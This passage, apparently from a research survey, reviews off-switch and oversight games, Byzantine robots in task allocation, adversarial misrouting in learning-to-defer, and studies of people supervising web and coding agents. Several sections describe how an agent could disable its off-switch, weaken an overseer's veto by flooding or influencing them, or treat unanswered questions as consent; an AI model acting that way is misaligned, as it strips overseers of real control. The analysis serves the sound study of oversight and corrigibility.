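If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant asks only about code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst outcome of running that code is only −1. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Because the assistant asks only when it has code for version 2.0, she also learns from the question which code it has.

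The assistant could do better still by telling her which code it has whenever it asks. She would then approve only matching code, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also show that an agent can defer less when it is able to say a little more, but not everything, or when the person has more information.

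They assume that the two sides share the same goals, that they interact only once, and that asking has no downside. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that without the last assumption, an agent that is certain what the person wants always disables the switch, because asking would lower its utility and could not change its decision. They advise people who value the switch not to penalise an agent for sending messages, because penalties give it a reason to stop asking.

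### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let an agent and a human learn when oversight is worthwhile. At each step, a fixed, already trained program proposes an action. A control layer chooses whether to carry out the action or refer it to the human, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the layer refers it and the human has chosen to oversee; otherwise, the action goes ahead.

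Their main theorem shows that a control layer that gains by switching from asking to acting at some point cannot make the human worse off by doing so, if two conditions hold. First, when either side gains by changing its own behaviour, one shared quantity rises by the same amount. Second, the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more questions.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward. The theorem is then obvious, because whatever helps one helps the other equally. But writing a reward that reflects what the human really wants is difficult, so Carey's objection applies again.

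Overman and Bayati's shared reward subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing, so someone has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe. They tested it in a grid world by putting lava across an efficient route the program had already learned. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human recognised lava but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the program by choosing a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and each side ended up intervening at about 28% of steps.

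In a second experiment, language models played both the agent and the human in 144 tasks involving tools such as email and smart locks. The researchers leave tests with real overseers to future work. The simulated overseer trained alongside the agent and was always available. A real one may be in a meeting when the agent asks a question, and in this game a question that nobody looks at has the same result as an approval.

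### An incentive to weaken the veto

The Oversight Game assumes that the agent does not try to influence how often people intervene. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent would have a reason to try if it treats its goal as settled and does not expect human intervention to correct its goal or its mistakes. For such an agent, a veto is only a risk. Suppose a robot is certain that its action is worth 10, but the person wrongly blocks one good action in ten. Deferring is worth 9, so the robot would gain 1 by making sure the person never intervened.

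A goal of promoting human welfare would not remove this incentive. It would rule out harming the population, but the agent could still manage the few people who hold the veto, for example by influencing them or making itself indispensable. Clark sets out when the harm to those few would deter the agent. In a simplified case, 1,000 overseers are responsible for a system that serves 10 million people, so the overseers equal 0.01% of the population. Even if they lost all their welfare by losing their independence, the agent would gain overall if it increased its expected success by more than 0.01% of the maximum.

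This calculation assumes that the goal is the sum of individual welfare and that only the overseers lose anything. It fails if people's autonomy is an absolute limit on the goal, if the loss of accountable oversight counts as a harm to everyone, or if the agent values its overseers' corrections highly enough. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled goals are in real systems. The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't show that any current model acts on it.

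An agent could weaken its overseer's veto without deceiving anyone. If it sends 200 requests for approval a day, the overseer may start approving them without reading them. The overseer could still stop the agent, but would rarely do so.

### Several agents with one overseer

Agents that would each defer when working alone may not defer when working together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes two agents that each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to ask the manager, because asking is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48.

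When both campaigns are possible and would share a budget, each agent launches without asking. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. These agents were already close to acting without asking, because in this model an agent stops deferring once it expects its action to be worth more than 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report the same effect for many other ways of combining two actions. The effect disappears if the value of both actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values.

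### Acquiescence compared with corrigibility

ALLIANCE robots could also give up a task, but for different reasons from those of a corrigible agent.

| | Acquiescence in ALLIANCE | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent yields to | Any teammate that announces the same task | A person entitled to stop or correct it |
| When it yields | After working for a set time without finishing | As soon as the person tells it to |
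| Role of its own estimate | Its lack of progress is the reason to yield | It yields even if it expects a worse result |
| What happens next | It may take the task up again | It leaves the task until an entitled person allows it to resume |

Acquiescence works well between equals, because a robot's failure over a long enough time is good evidence that another should try. But a robot with acquiescence alone would ignore a person's order to stop until its own time limit ran out. If it instead obeyed every teammate as it would an authorised person, any faulty machine could make it drop its work.

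Giving each ALLIANCE robot a stop button would not be enough either. Suppose a person stops robot A because the floor it is cleaning is unsafe. A stops announcing the task, so robot B's motivation rises at the fast rate, and B soon takes over the cleaning. Each robot would obey its own button, but the team would carry on with the job the person wanted to stop. The order has to apply to the task and reach every agent that could take the task over. Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement covers agents that an agent creates, but not its existing teammates.

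### When silence counts as consent

If an agent asks a person for a decision and acts when they don't reply in time, it may be treating silence as consent. The person no longer has the right to decide, only to object before the deadline. In the off-switch game, the robot can treat being allowed to continue as approval because the person has seen the proposal and chosen not to stop it, but someone who never saw the agent's message hasn't made that choice.

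The earlier example can show how much the agent learns from the person's silence. Suppose she blocks every harmful action she sees in time. The agent could go ahead unless she objects, or drop the action unless she approves it. The table leaves out any losses from delay.

| Chance that she sees the proposal in time | Value of going ahead unless she objects | Value of dropping it unless she approves | Chance of harm if the agent acts on her silence |
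|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 7 | 0% |
| 90% | 6.4 | 6.3 | 4% |
| 50% | 4 | 3.5 | 18% |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 30% |

Going ahead is slightly better, but only because the agent already expected the action to be worth 1 without asking anyone. If a harmful action were worth −30 instead of −20, acting without her would be worth −2, and dropping the action would be better whenever she might miss the message. If the agent goes ahead after a timeout and she has not seen the question, it is acting on its own estimate rather than her decision, and it would be false to record the result as her approval.

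The agent may also control how likely the human is to see its question. It can ask at two in the morning, set a short deadline, or bury the request among many others. An agent that benefits when she doesn't reply has a reason to do these things, so someone else should set the deadline and choose the channel.

The usual reply, that inaction also does harm, is correct but justifies only as much action as the harm requires. The first version of Electric Elves sometimes waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in a meeting room, and a rule against all timeouts would let an absent person block everything. If a driver faints, the car should not keep driving until the driver answers. It may slow down and stop, but the driver's silence does not justify choosing a new destination.

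An agent can often reduce the harm from waiting and still leave the decision open by asking another authorised person or taking a step that the first person can reverse. If reversing the action in the example cut the possible loss from 20 to 4, acting without a reply would be worth 7 − 1.2 = 5.8 even if nobody saw the message. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should look for ways to put questions to people while it continues working on long tasks, and make its choices clear and reversible. It should also be especially cautious before destructive actions, when a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

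Consent given in advance is a better basis for a timeout than silence. If a manager has agreed that her software may pay routine bills under 500 dollars when she does not answer within a day, the software is carrying out a decision she has made. It has no such permission for a payment of 50,000 dollars, even if it predicts with high confidence that she would agree. If she has told it to hold a payment until she has phoned the bank, the software can remind her or contact her deputy, but her silence does not cancel the instruction.

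## False bids and false claims, 2009 to 2026

Rules for takeover and reassignment rely on what the parties report about themselves, such as a bid, a position or the start of work. A robot may send false reports because it has been hacked, because a sensor has failed, or because its owner profits from them. Researchers call such a robot Byzantine. Teammates receive the same false message in each case, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A fine can deter an owner from lying but won't fix a faulty sensor.

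### A bid that outlasts its bidder

In CBBA, the method in which robots compare bids without an auctioneer, each robot stores the highest bid it has received for every task and bids only if it can beat that. *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation* (Wang, Hudack and Mou, 2021) points out that one dishonest robot can block all the tasks permanently. If it makes enormous bids and then leaves the network, its bids stay in the other robots' records and no robot can beat them.

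In the earlier example with robots A, B and C, the highest honest bid was 12. If a fourth robot bid 1,000 on each of the three tasks and then left, the honest robots would never do any of them.

Wang and colleagues' repair, called IACA, makes every robot bid again in each round and ignores bids sent in earlier rounds. The robots pass the highest bids to one another until they all have the same list, and each robot then adds at most one task it has won to its own plan. In the first round after the fourth robot left, B would win task 1 with a bid of 12, A would win task 2 with 8, and C would win task 3 with 9, which is the allocation CBBA reaches when nobody interferes.

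Fresh bids also move work away from a slow robot, because a robot bids less for a task the longer it expects to take. Suppose a task's value starts at 10 and falls by 5% every minute. A robot that expects to finish it in 5 minutes bids 7.7. If an earlier job delays that robot by 10 minutes, its next bid is 4.6, and a teammate that could finish in 12 minutes wins with a bid of 5.4. This works only if the delayed robot notices the delay.

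Wang and colleagues simulated an attack on what appears to have been a team of four robots with 60 tasks. A dishonest robot joined in round 3 and left in round 8. Under CBBA, the team's total reward fell to zero and stayed there. Under IACA, the reward stopped rising during the attack and began to rise again as soon as the dishonest robot left. The printed rules suggest a worse result during the attack, because a robot should drop any task in its plan on which it is outbid. Even if every plan had emptied, the robots could have rebuilt them after the attack.

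In simulations with 20 robots and no attack, IACA's total reward was within about 0.2% of CBBA's. But Wang and colleagues show only one attack, by one robot, on a team whose members all update at the same time. IACA also does nothing about a dishonest robot that stays and keeps bidding. Wang and colleagues argue that such a robot would expose itself, but someone would still have to detect and remove it. A bid slightly above the honest ones would be much harder to notice than an enormous one.

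### False claims under ALLIANCE

Parker designed ALLIANCE to tolerate faults but assumed that robots do not lie. The following analysis applies ALLIANCE's published rules to a robot that does lie, using reasoning rather than an experiment.

A teammate that announces a task and then does nothing can delay an idle robot only for a limited time, because each teammate can reset the robot's motivation only once per task. With the earlier threshold of 100, slow rate of 2 per second and patience time of 50 seconds, one false announcement delays the robot by at most 50 seconds, and four dishonest teammates taking turns could delay it by 200 seconds.

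This limit depends on the robot being able to identify the sender of each announcement. If one machine could make announcements under many names, it could cause a reset under each name. The team would need a fixed list of members and signed messages to prevent that.

A false claim can do more damage when a robot is already working on the task. In ALLIANCE, the holder of a task yields after a set time if another robot has announced the same task. Suppose an honest holder with a worn gripper would finish in 80 seconds if left alone, but yields after 65 if another robot has announced the task. If a dishonest teammate announces the task 10 seconds after the holder starts and keeps announcing it, the holder stops at 65 seconds, leaving nobody working on the task.

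By then the holder's patience with the teammate has run out, so its motivation climbs at the fast rate and it starts again within a few seconds. If the task is moving pucks, the holder continues from where it stopped and needs only another 15 seconds. If the holder has to start from scratch, it stops after 65 seconds again, and this can repeat forever. The limit on resets ensures that the task keeps being started, but doesn't guarantee that it gets finished. Parker's termination proof excludes this case by requiring each attempt to reduce the remaining work.

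A faster teammate could still take over the task. One possible fix is to let each teammate make the holder yield only once per task, just as each can cause only one reset.

One L-ALLIANCE rule, "Give robots a fighting chance", also rewards slowness. It sets the patience time from the task holder's record, so a robot that took 300 seconds on every training attempt would get about 300 seconds before another robot took over its task. Rules based on the newcomer's time do not have this weakness.

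### One dishonest robot in a small team

Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems*, measured how much damage one dishonest robot could do in five kinds of team job. They took the software from published designs and from packages for the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source platform. Most of the simulations used three to five wheeled robots in a room 14 metres square, with ten runs for each setting. For comparison, they also ran each job with an honest team and with a team in which one robot did nothing.

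In three of the jobs, the dishonest robot won tasks by making false claims about its position, its availability or the value of its bids, then left the tasks undone. The table shows how much longer its team took than an honest team of the same size. The three figures in a cell are for teams of three, four and five robots.

| Job | One robot idle | One robot making false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting targets, assigned by a central server | 26%, 23%, 12% | Never finished |
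| Mapping, assigned by a central server | 18%, 13%, 4% | 56%, 36%, 31% |
| Mapping, assigned by the robots' own bids | Longer, but finished | Never finished |

A robot that makes false claims does more harm than an idle one because it also keeps other robots from working. In the first job, the server gave each target to the nearest free robot, so the dishonest robot got every target and the team visited none. In the second, the server handed out several areas at once and each robot could hold only one, so the honest robots always had something to do. Limiting how many tasks a robot could hold therefore contained the damage, even though nobody had identified the dishonest robot.

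A timeout could have returned the undone tasks to the server, but the same robot might have won them again unless the server also excluded it from later assignments, as the watcher in MURDOCH did with the robot with dead motors.

In the centrally controlled mapping job, false maps did more harm than false claims about position and availability. After the server merged the dishonest robot's map with the others, the merged map's accuracy fell almost to zero and never recovered. When robots navigated by their own maps instead, they explored the whole area but could not combine their maps at the end.

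Deng and colleagues repeated three of the jobs with three real robots in a 2.5 by 5 metre maze, and the results followed the same pattern. With false claims about tasks, two jobs never finished and the third, centrally controlled mapping, took 28% longer.

One suggested defence is to check robots' reports against physical limits. If a robot claims to be beside one target and, a moment later, beside another across the room, it would have had to exceed its top speed, so at least one claim is false. This check takes little computation and would catch crude lies, but an attacker who knew the limits could stay within them. Another suggestion is for robots to verify information with their neighbours, but this requires a large, well-connected team and leaves fewer messages for the task itself.

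### Accusations between robots

In W-MSR, an established method that uses neighbours, each robot discards the most extreme values it receives. The designer has to choose in advance how many dishonest robots, F, the team should tolerate, and each robot then needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours. Tolerating one dishonest robot takes 3 neighbours, which is impossible in a team of three because each robot has at most 2. Tolerating a hundred takes 201.

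Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, proposed a blocklist instead. A robot that catches another in a contradiction sends out a signed accusation, and honest robots pass it on. If honest robots never accuse wrongly, every accusation involves at least one dishonest robot. Each robot selects as many accusations as possible without any robot appearing in more than one, then ignores observations from both the accuser and the accused in each. All the robots use the same algorithm, so once they have received the same accusations they block the same teammates.

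Blocking the accuser as well limits abuse, though it seems harsh. A dishonest robot can accuse ten honest teammates, but it can belong to only one pair, so it can get at most one of them blocked.

Wardega and colleagues tested the protocol in simulation on three jobs:

- Following a moving target, with 200 honest robots and 100 dishonest ones.
- Synchronising clocks, with 100 honest and 45 dishonest.
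- Estimating positions, with 120 honest and 50 dishonest.

In each job, the honest robots eventually blocked all the dishonest ones, and the errors returned to normal. This took about 400 time steps in the clock test. For target tracking, the paper gives about 400 steps in one place and 200 in another. W-MSR did much worse at tracking. It stopped information about the target from spreading when set to tolerate all 100 dishonest robots, and only part of the team could follow the target when it was set to tolerate 15.

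The dishonest robots could still do harm until they were blocked, and some clocks were wrong by 1,000 steps before then. Blocking 100 dishonest robots also meant blocking 100 honest accusers, half of the honest team. In the paper's illustration with seven robots, one of the two blocked honest robots is the one that can see the target. A blocked robot can still follow the target and pass on messages, but the team loses its observations. In an auction, the same block would presumably stop it from winning tasks.

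The team also needs enough different accusers. If two dishonest robots have only one accuser between them, that accuser can be paired with only one of them, and the other remains trusted.

The simulated attackers sent false observations but no false accusations, so only the proof supports the limit of one blocked honest robot per dishonest one. The proof assumes that nobody can forge an identity, that the team's membership is fixed, and that honest robots never accuse wrongly. The last assumption is the hardest to meet when deciding on a takeover. In the tests, robots accused each other of physically impossible behavior, such as sending a report that crossed the network faster than any message could. An accusation that a teammate "has done nothing for a minute" is much less reliable, because the teammate may be slow or have paused on purpose. If one honest robot wrongly accuses another, the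 protocol can block both, and the limit no longer holds. Accusations are therefore better suited to false positions or false claims of completion than to slowness.

### Paying for honest bids

A self-interested participant usually wants more money or less work, not to harm the team. For example, a user of Electric Elves could avoid giving a talk by ignoring the question. The right payments can remove such a participant's reason to lie.

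Suppose delivery robots owned by different companies bid for a job, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid. A robot whose real cost is 6 would make no profit by bidding 6, so it would try to guess the next-lowest bid, say 9, and bid just below that. If it guessed too high, a robot with higher costs would get the job.

In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder still wins but is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. The robot can now bid its real cost of 6, receive 9 and make a profit of 3. A higher bid would not raise its payment, and a bid above 9 would lose it the job. A lower bid would change the outcome only if a rival had bid less than 6. If the rival had bid 5, the robot could win by bidding 4, but it would receive 5 for work that cost it 6. Bidding its real cost is therefore the best choice whatever the others do.

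The argument holds only if the bidders value the payments. TraderBots used virtual money, which guides robots programmed to maximise it but gives an attacker no reason to be honest. Bidders must also bid independently. If the rival agreed to bid 20 instead of 9, the winner would receive 11 more, which the two could share.

The buyer also has to verify that the winner can do the work. If payment came with the award, a robot that couldn't do the job could bid 0, collect the money and do nothing. Paying only for completed work solves most of this problem. A robot that spends 6 on each attempt and succeeds half the time breaks even at a payment of 12, so its best bid is 12, and a reliable robot with a cost of 9 wins. But this requires the unreliable robot to know its own success rate, and the MURDOCH robot with dead motors would have bid as if it were healthy.

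Checking every job can use a lot of resources. *Market-Based Coordination and Auditing Mechanisms for Self-Interested Multi-Robot Systems* (Ham, 2009) develops a way for robots to audit each other and adjust the amount of auditing as conditions change. Mathematical analysis and software simulations suggested that it would detect cheating with high probability without too many messages.

The larger the penalty for cheating, the fewer jobs a team needs to audit. If a robot gains 3 units by cheating unnoticed and loses 27 when caught, auditing just over 10% of jobs makes cheating unprofitable. If it loses only 3 when caught, the team has to audit more than half.

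Ham also found honest behaviour to be evolutionarily stable: a few cheats in a mostly honest population do worse than the rest, so cheating does not spread. In the simulations, honesty became dominant even when few participants were honest at first. These results apply to participants that adopt whatever strategy works best for them. A penalty cannot deter a robot that has not detected its own fault, although an audit may still reveal it.

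### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method that uses data to train a rule for sending each case either to a model or to a person or other expert. The name can mislead, because the rule hands over a case when it calculates that the expert will do better, while a corrigible agent accepts a person's decision even when its own calculation favours acting.

Training usually penalises wrong answers and adds a small penalty for consulting an expert. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.05 for asking a radiologist, who is wrong 10% of the time. The average penalty for deferring is then 0.15, so the model should defer to the radiologist on any scan where its own chance of error is above 15%.

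Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to see, can make such a rule send the image to the wrong model or expert. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the model and experts are fixed before the routing rule is trained. The changes did not affect the experts' answers, so all of the loss came from misrouting. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn to answer and to route at the same time, where an altered image can disrupt both.

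Both papers also propose a fix, which is to train the system to keep its preferences stable when an image changes slightly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without this training. The last column covers changes meant to force a particular outcome. In the two-stage test, that outcome was sending the image to the weakest expert, and in the other tests it was a randomly chosen answer or expert.

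| Test | Training | Unaltered images | Altered to cause any error | Altered to force an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, photos in 100 categories | Ordinary | 72.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| Two-stage, photos in 100 categories | Repaired | 67.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| One-stage, photos in 10 categories | Ordinary | 82.7 | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| One-stage, photos in 10 categories | Repaired | 75.6 | 52.0 | 68.7 |
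| One-stage, skin images in 7 categories | Ordinary | 83.4 | 30.8 | 27.1 |
| One-stage, skin images in 7 categories | Repaired | 81.8 | 71.1 | 80.7 |

The repair lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so its value depends on how often someone alters them. In the two-stage test, it loses 5.8 points on unaltered images and gains 32.6 on those altered to cause any error, so it gives more correct answers overall if more than about 15% of images are altered. The threshold is 22% for the one-stage test with photos, but only 4% for the skin images. An attacker might target the few cases that matter most, which would justify the repair at lower rates.

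The experts in these image tests were other models or simulations, not people. A dermatologist who received an image from outside their specialty might notice and pass it on, which a simulated expert cannot do. People also get tired, which the tests leave out. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume a person's accuracy stays the same however many cases they receive. It describes a rule that tracks accumulated fatigue and sends more cases to the model as the person tires. An attacker who flooded a person with easy cases could therefore make their later answers worse under the older rules, or cause the newer rule to stop consulting them.

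The two-stage paper also describes a financial motive. If a specialist is paid per case, someone who shares in the fees could profit by steering cases to that specialist. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes similar risks in software that chooses which language model answers a query. A manipulated query can reach a model that is more expensive, less capable or less secure than the right one, and the user may be unable to tell.

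Misrouting can also keep a case from the person who should decide it. A fixed rule, such as sending every payment over 500 dollars to a manager, is harder to manipulate than a trained router because it depends only on the amount. Someone could still split a large payment into several small ones.

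## Language-model agents at work with people and with each other, 2024 to 2026

Language-model agents can browse websites, edit designs and write software, sometimes for hours without help. When a task passes between an agent and a person, it is usually the person who takes over. Researchers have measured how often people do this and why. They have published much less about agents that take over from slow people, partly because the best-known products either wait for an answer or get permission in advance. Coding agents also take tasks from each other, and most of the evidence on that comes from the developers who built the teams of agents.

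### Why people take over from web agents

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues recorded 20 people each doing 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Ten of the tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten. People could pause the agent at any step, do something themselves and let it continue. In the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person 1.6. In the tasks people chose, the agent took 6.1 and the person 0.9. Guo and colleagues also report a total of 1,476 human steps, but these averages imply only about 500.

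People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got into a loop, went against a preference (often one they had not mentioned), or met something on a page that it could not handle, such as a captcha. Some took control before anything had gone wrong, to avoid an error they could not undo.

Guo and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the participants into four groups:

- "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to keep control.
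- "Hands-on" users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- "Collaborative" users stepped in earlier and consistently handed the task back.
- "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in.

The researchers set the number of groups at four, and 20 people are too few to show that the same groups would appear elsewhere. The measure of handing back is also crude, because it counts only cases in which the agent acts again. Someone who does only the last step of a task is therefore counted as not handing it back, so some "takeover" users may just have made the final click.

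### Predicting when a person will step in

An agent that could predict when its user would intervene could ask before acting. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict this at every step and tested them on 251 steps, including 37 where the user had intervened. They report that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points, but the untrained models had been right less than a quarter of the time. Always predicting no intervention would have been right 85.3% of the time, the same as the best trained model.

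The published scores for each model imply the following counts.

| Model | Interventions it predicted (of 37) | Unneeded questions (at the other 214 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on this task | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 |

Training made Gemma much better at staying quiet, but it still missed 29 of the 37 interventions. The trained model is the best in the table if missing an intervention is five times as bad as asking an unneeded question, but if it is ten times as bad, the agent should ask at every step.

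Guo and colleagues then built trained models into the web agent. Sixteen people rated this version 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the version without the models. The result is encouraging but weak, because only four of the 16 had used both versions and people were not randomly assigned to a version.

### Sharing a canvas

A person can also take over part of a task while the agent works on the rest. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied this with professional designers and an agent that worked in Figma, a design program. The first version of the agent compared the canvas before and after each of its actions but could not tell who had made each change. It sometimes misread the designers' edits or reversed them, and the designers who experienced this stopped intervening. Chiou and colleagues had seen a similar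 conflict when software took control back from people operating robots.

The second version, CLEO, kept separate records of its own changes and the user's. It revised its plan only if the user's changes conflicted with the plan or suggested a new direction. Twelve designers used it for two tasks, making 255 requests. The categories below overlap because a designer could do several things during one request.

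| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70% |
| Left the agent alone and did something else | 69% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 34% |
| Gave new instructions | 27% |
| Stopped the agent | 7% |

Designers who worked at the same time as the agent sometimes did one of its remaining subtasks while it worked on another. Others copied its unfinished work and developed the copy separately, so they could proceed without taking anything from the agent. This resembles the backup copies of tasks in Google's MapReduce, except that the designer could keep both results.

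In about 15% of requests, designers worked alongside the agent because they wanted to see or use a result sooner so that they could plan what to do next. They never stopped the agent for this reason. They stopped it when they noticed poor work or a misunderstanding, or thought of a new task for it.

Some designers noticed a problem but did not intervene, because they had their own work to do and correcting the agent seemed like too much trouble. Others held back because they wanted to see what the agent could do. An agent that learned only from interventions would treat the lack of correction as approval in both cases.

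Everyone in the second study used CLEO, so the study shows how people behave when an agent tracks their edits, but not how many conflicts the tracking prevented.

### Asking for help

People would not have to watch an agent that asked for help at the right moments. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tests this with two models from 2025 on tasks in VS Code, a code editor. In one arrangement, an expert watched the agent, took over when it went seriously wrong and then handed the task back. In the other, the agent could ask the expert to perform an action. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

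| Model and type of task | Agent alone | Expert could take over | Agent could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, multi-step | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, multi-step | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

Asking made little difference because the agents never asked during basic tasks and asked only 0.2 to 0.3 times per multi-step task. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 18 basic tasks and 15 multi-step ones, but the gap between the two arrangements is too large to be due to chance.

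Supervising the agent may have taken the expert longer than doing the task alone. With GPT-5, the expert stepped in 2.9 times per multi-step task and spent 48 seconds acting, not counting the time spent watching. Experts working alone needed an average of 83 seconds per multi-step task across all the programs in the benchmark.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) let people monitor and override a web agent on pages designed to manipulate users. The supervised agent avoided more of the manipulation, but supervision narrowed people's attention and increased their mental effort.

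### How often people interrupt a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seems to ask questions much more readily in everyday use than the agents in *ProSoftArena*. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of Claude Code's use from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

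People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of work between the user's messages. More experienced people interrupted it in about 9%. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users apparently relied less on approving each step and more on stepping in when something went wrong.

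| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
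| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 17% figure is the closest measure of human impatience with a working agent. If it applies equally to experienced users, they interrupt about 1.5% of turns for this reason. But the median turn lasts only 45 seconds, so most turns end before users have time to lose patience.

The category combines agents that were slow, agents that were stuck and agents that did more than the user wanted, so it can't show how many of the interrupted turns would have succeeded. A person who interrupts an agent too early wastes some work but does not exceed their authority, because the task was theirs. An agent that interrupts a slow person too early could waste work and also exceed its authority.

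These figures come from one company's product, and a Claude model classified the reasons. They also describe models older than those in use at the end of 2026.

### When to speak in a group

An agent that notices a group making no progress can say so without taking over anyone's work. In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that reads a group's conversation and decides at each turn whether to speak. It looks for eight kinds of breakdown, including a plan with no owner or deadline, a forgotten constraint, and a discussion that keeps repeating itself. If it finds one that warrants speaking up, it chooses a routine for that kind of problem and writes a short message to the group.

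The people who reviewed the harder test cases had instructions to choose silence if the group was already resolving the problem, so a breakdown alone did not justify speaking. The same rule is useful for takeover, because a task holder who has noticed the delay and is dealing with it rarely needs another agent or person to start the task.

The test used 3,244 moments from conversations, about three quarters of them from real meetings and software discussions. Half were labeled as calling for a message and half as calling for silence. GPT-5.4 replied at every moment that called for silence when used as an ordinary chatbot, and at 39% of them when used with ProACT. With ProACT, it also stayed silent at about 28% of the moments that called for a message, though the language model used to grade the results rated most of those silences acceptable.

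The comparison favours ProACT, because the ordinary chatbot had no step for deciding whether to stay silent. The even split also hides how often ProACT might interrupt a real conversation, where most turns need no help. If one turn in 20 called for a message, only about 9% of ProACT's messages would come at the right time at these rates.

The judge accepted 65% of the chatbot's replies at moments labelled for silence, so its verdicts often differed from the labels on whether an interruption did harm. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they need studies with live groups, whose members might start to treat the agent's messages as authoritative.

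### When the user does not answer

By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. If it has a question, it stops and waits. Anthropic also provides a screen that groups a user's sessions by status and lists those awaiting an answer under "Needs input".

An agent that waits for the user leaves the decision with them, but one busy person can then hold up many agents. If each agent works for 15 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of an engineer's attention, the engineer can keep about eight agents busy. With 20 agents, each would wait 23 minutes for every 15 minutes it worked. OpenAI describes this problem among its own engineers, whose attention became the bottleneck once they ran many coding agents at once.

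Users can avoid the delay by giving permission beforehand. They can let Claude Code approve its own actions, or set a goal and leave the agent to pursue it. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* gives the example of a mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that repeats a cycle of planning, acting, testing and reviewing until the work meets the user's criteria.

Neither arrangement needs the rule that caused trouble in Electric Elves, "ask, wait five minutes, then decide". The agent either waits without treating silence as consent or has permission in advance and so has no reason to ask.

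Advance permission has a different weakness in that it can cover actions the user never thought about. Tang and colleagues describe a web agent running on GPT-4o that had to subscribe to a content creator. The page misleadingly suggested that subscribing required consent to personalised advertising, and the agent consented without checking with the user.

A compromise is to let the agent take reversible steps freely and wait before any others. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions would wait before about four of them rather than before every one. However, the estimate relies on a model that classified each action separately, and a step that looks reversible by itself may not be once later steps have built on it.

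### How coding agents claim tasks

In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code. They worked for two weeks without a manager, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it created a text file in a shared folder and named the file after the task. The agents shared files through Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Git rejects an upload if someone else has changed the shared copy since the agent last downloaded it. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to download the first one's changes, found the file and chose another task. An agent deleted its file when it had finished the task and uploaded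 the result.

The same idea works without Git. In course slides from UT Austin, a folder replaces the text file, because only one program can create a folder with a given name.

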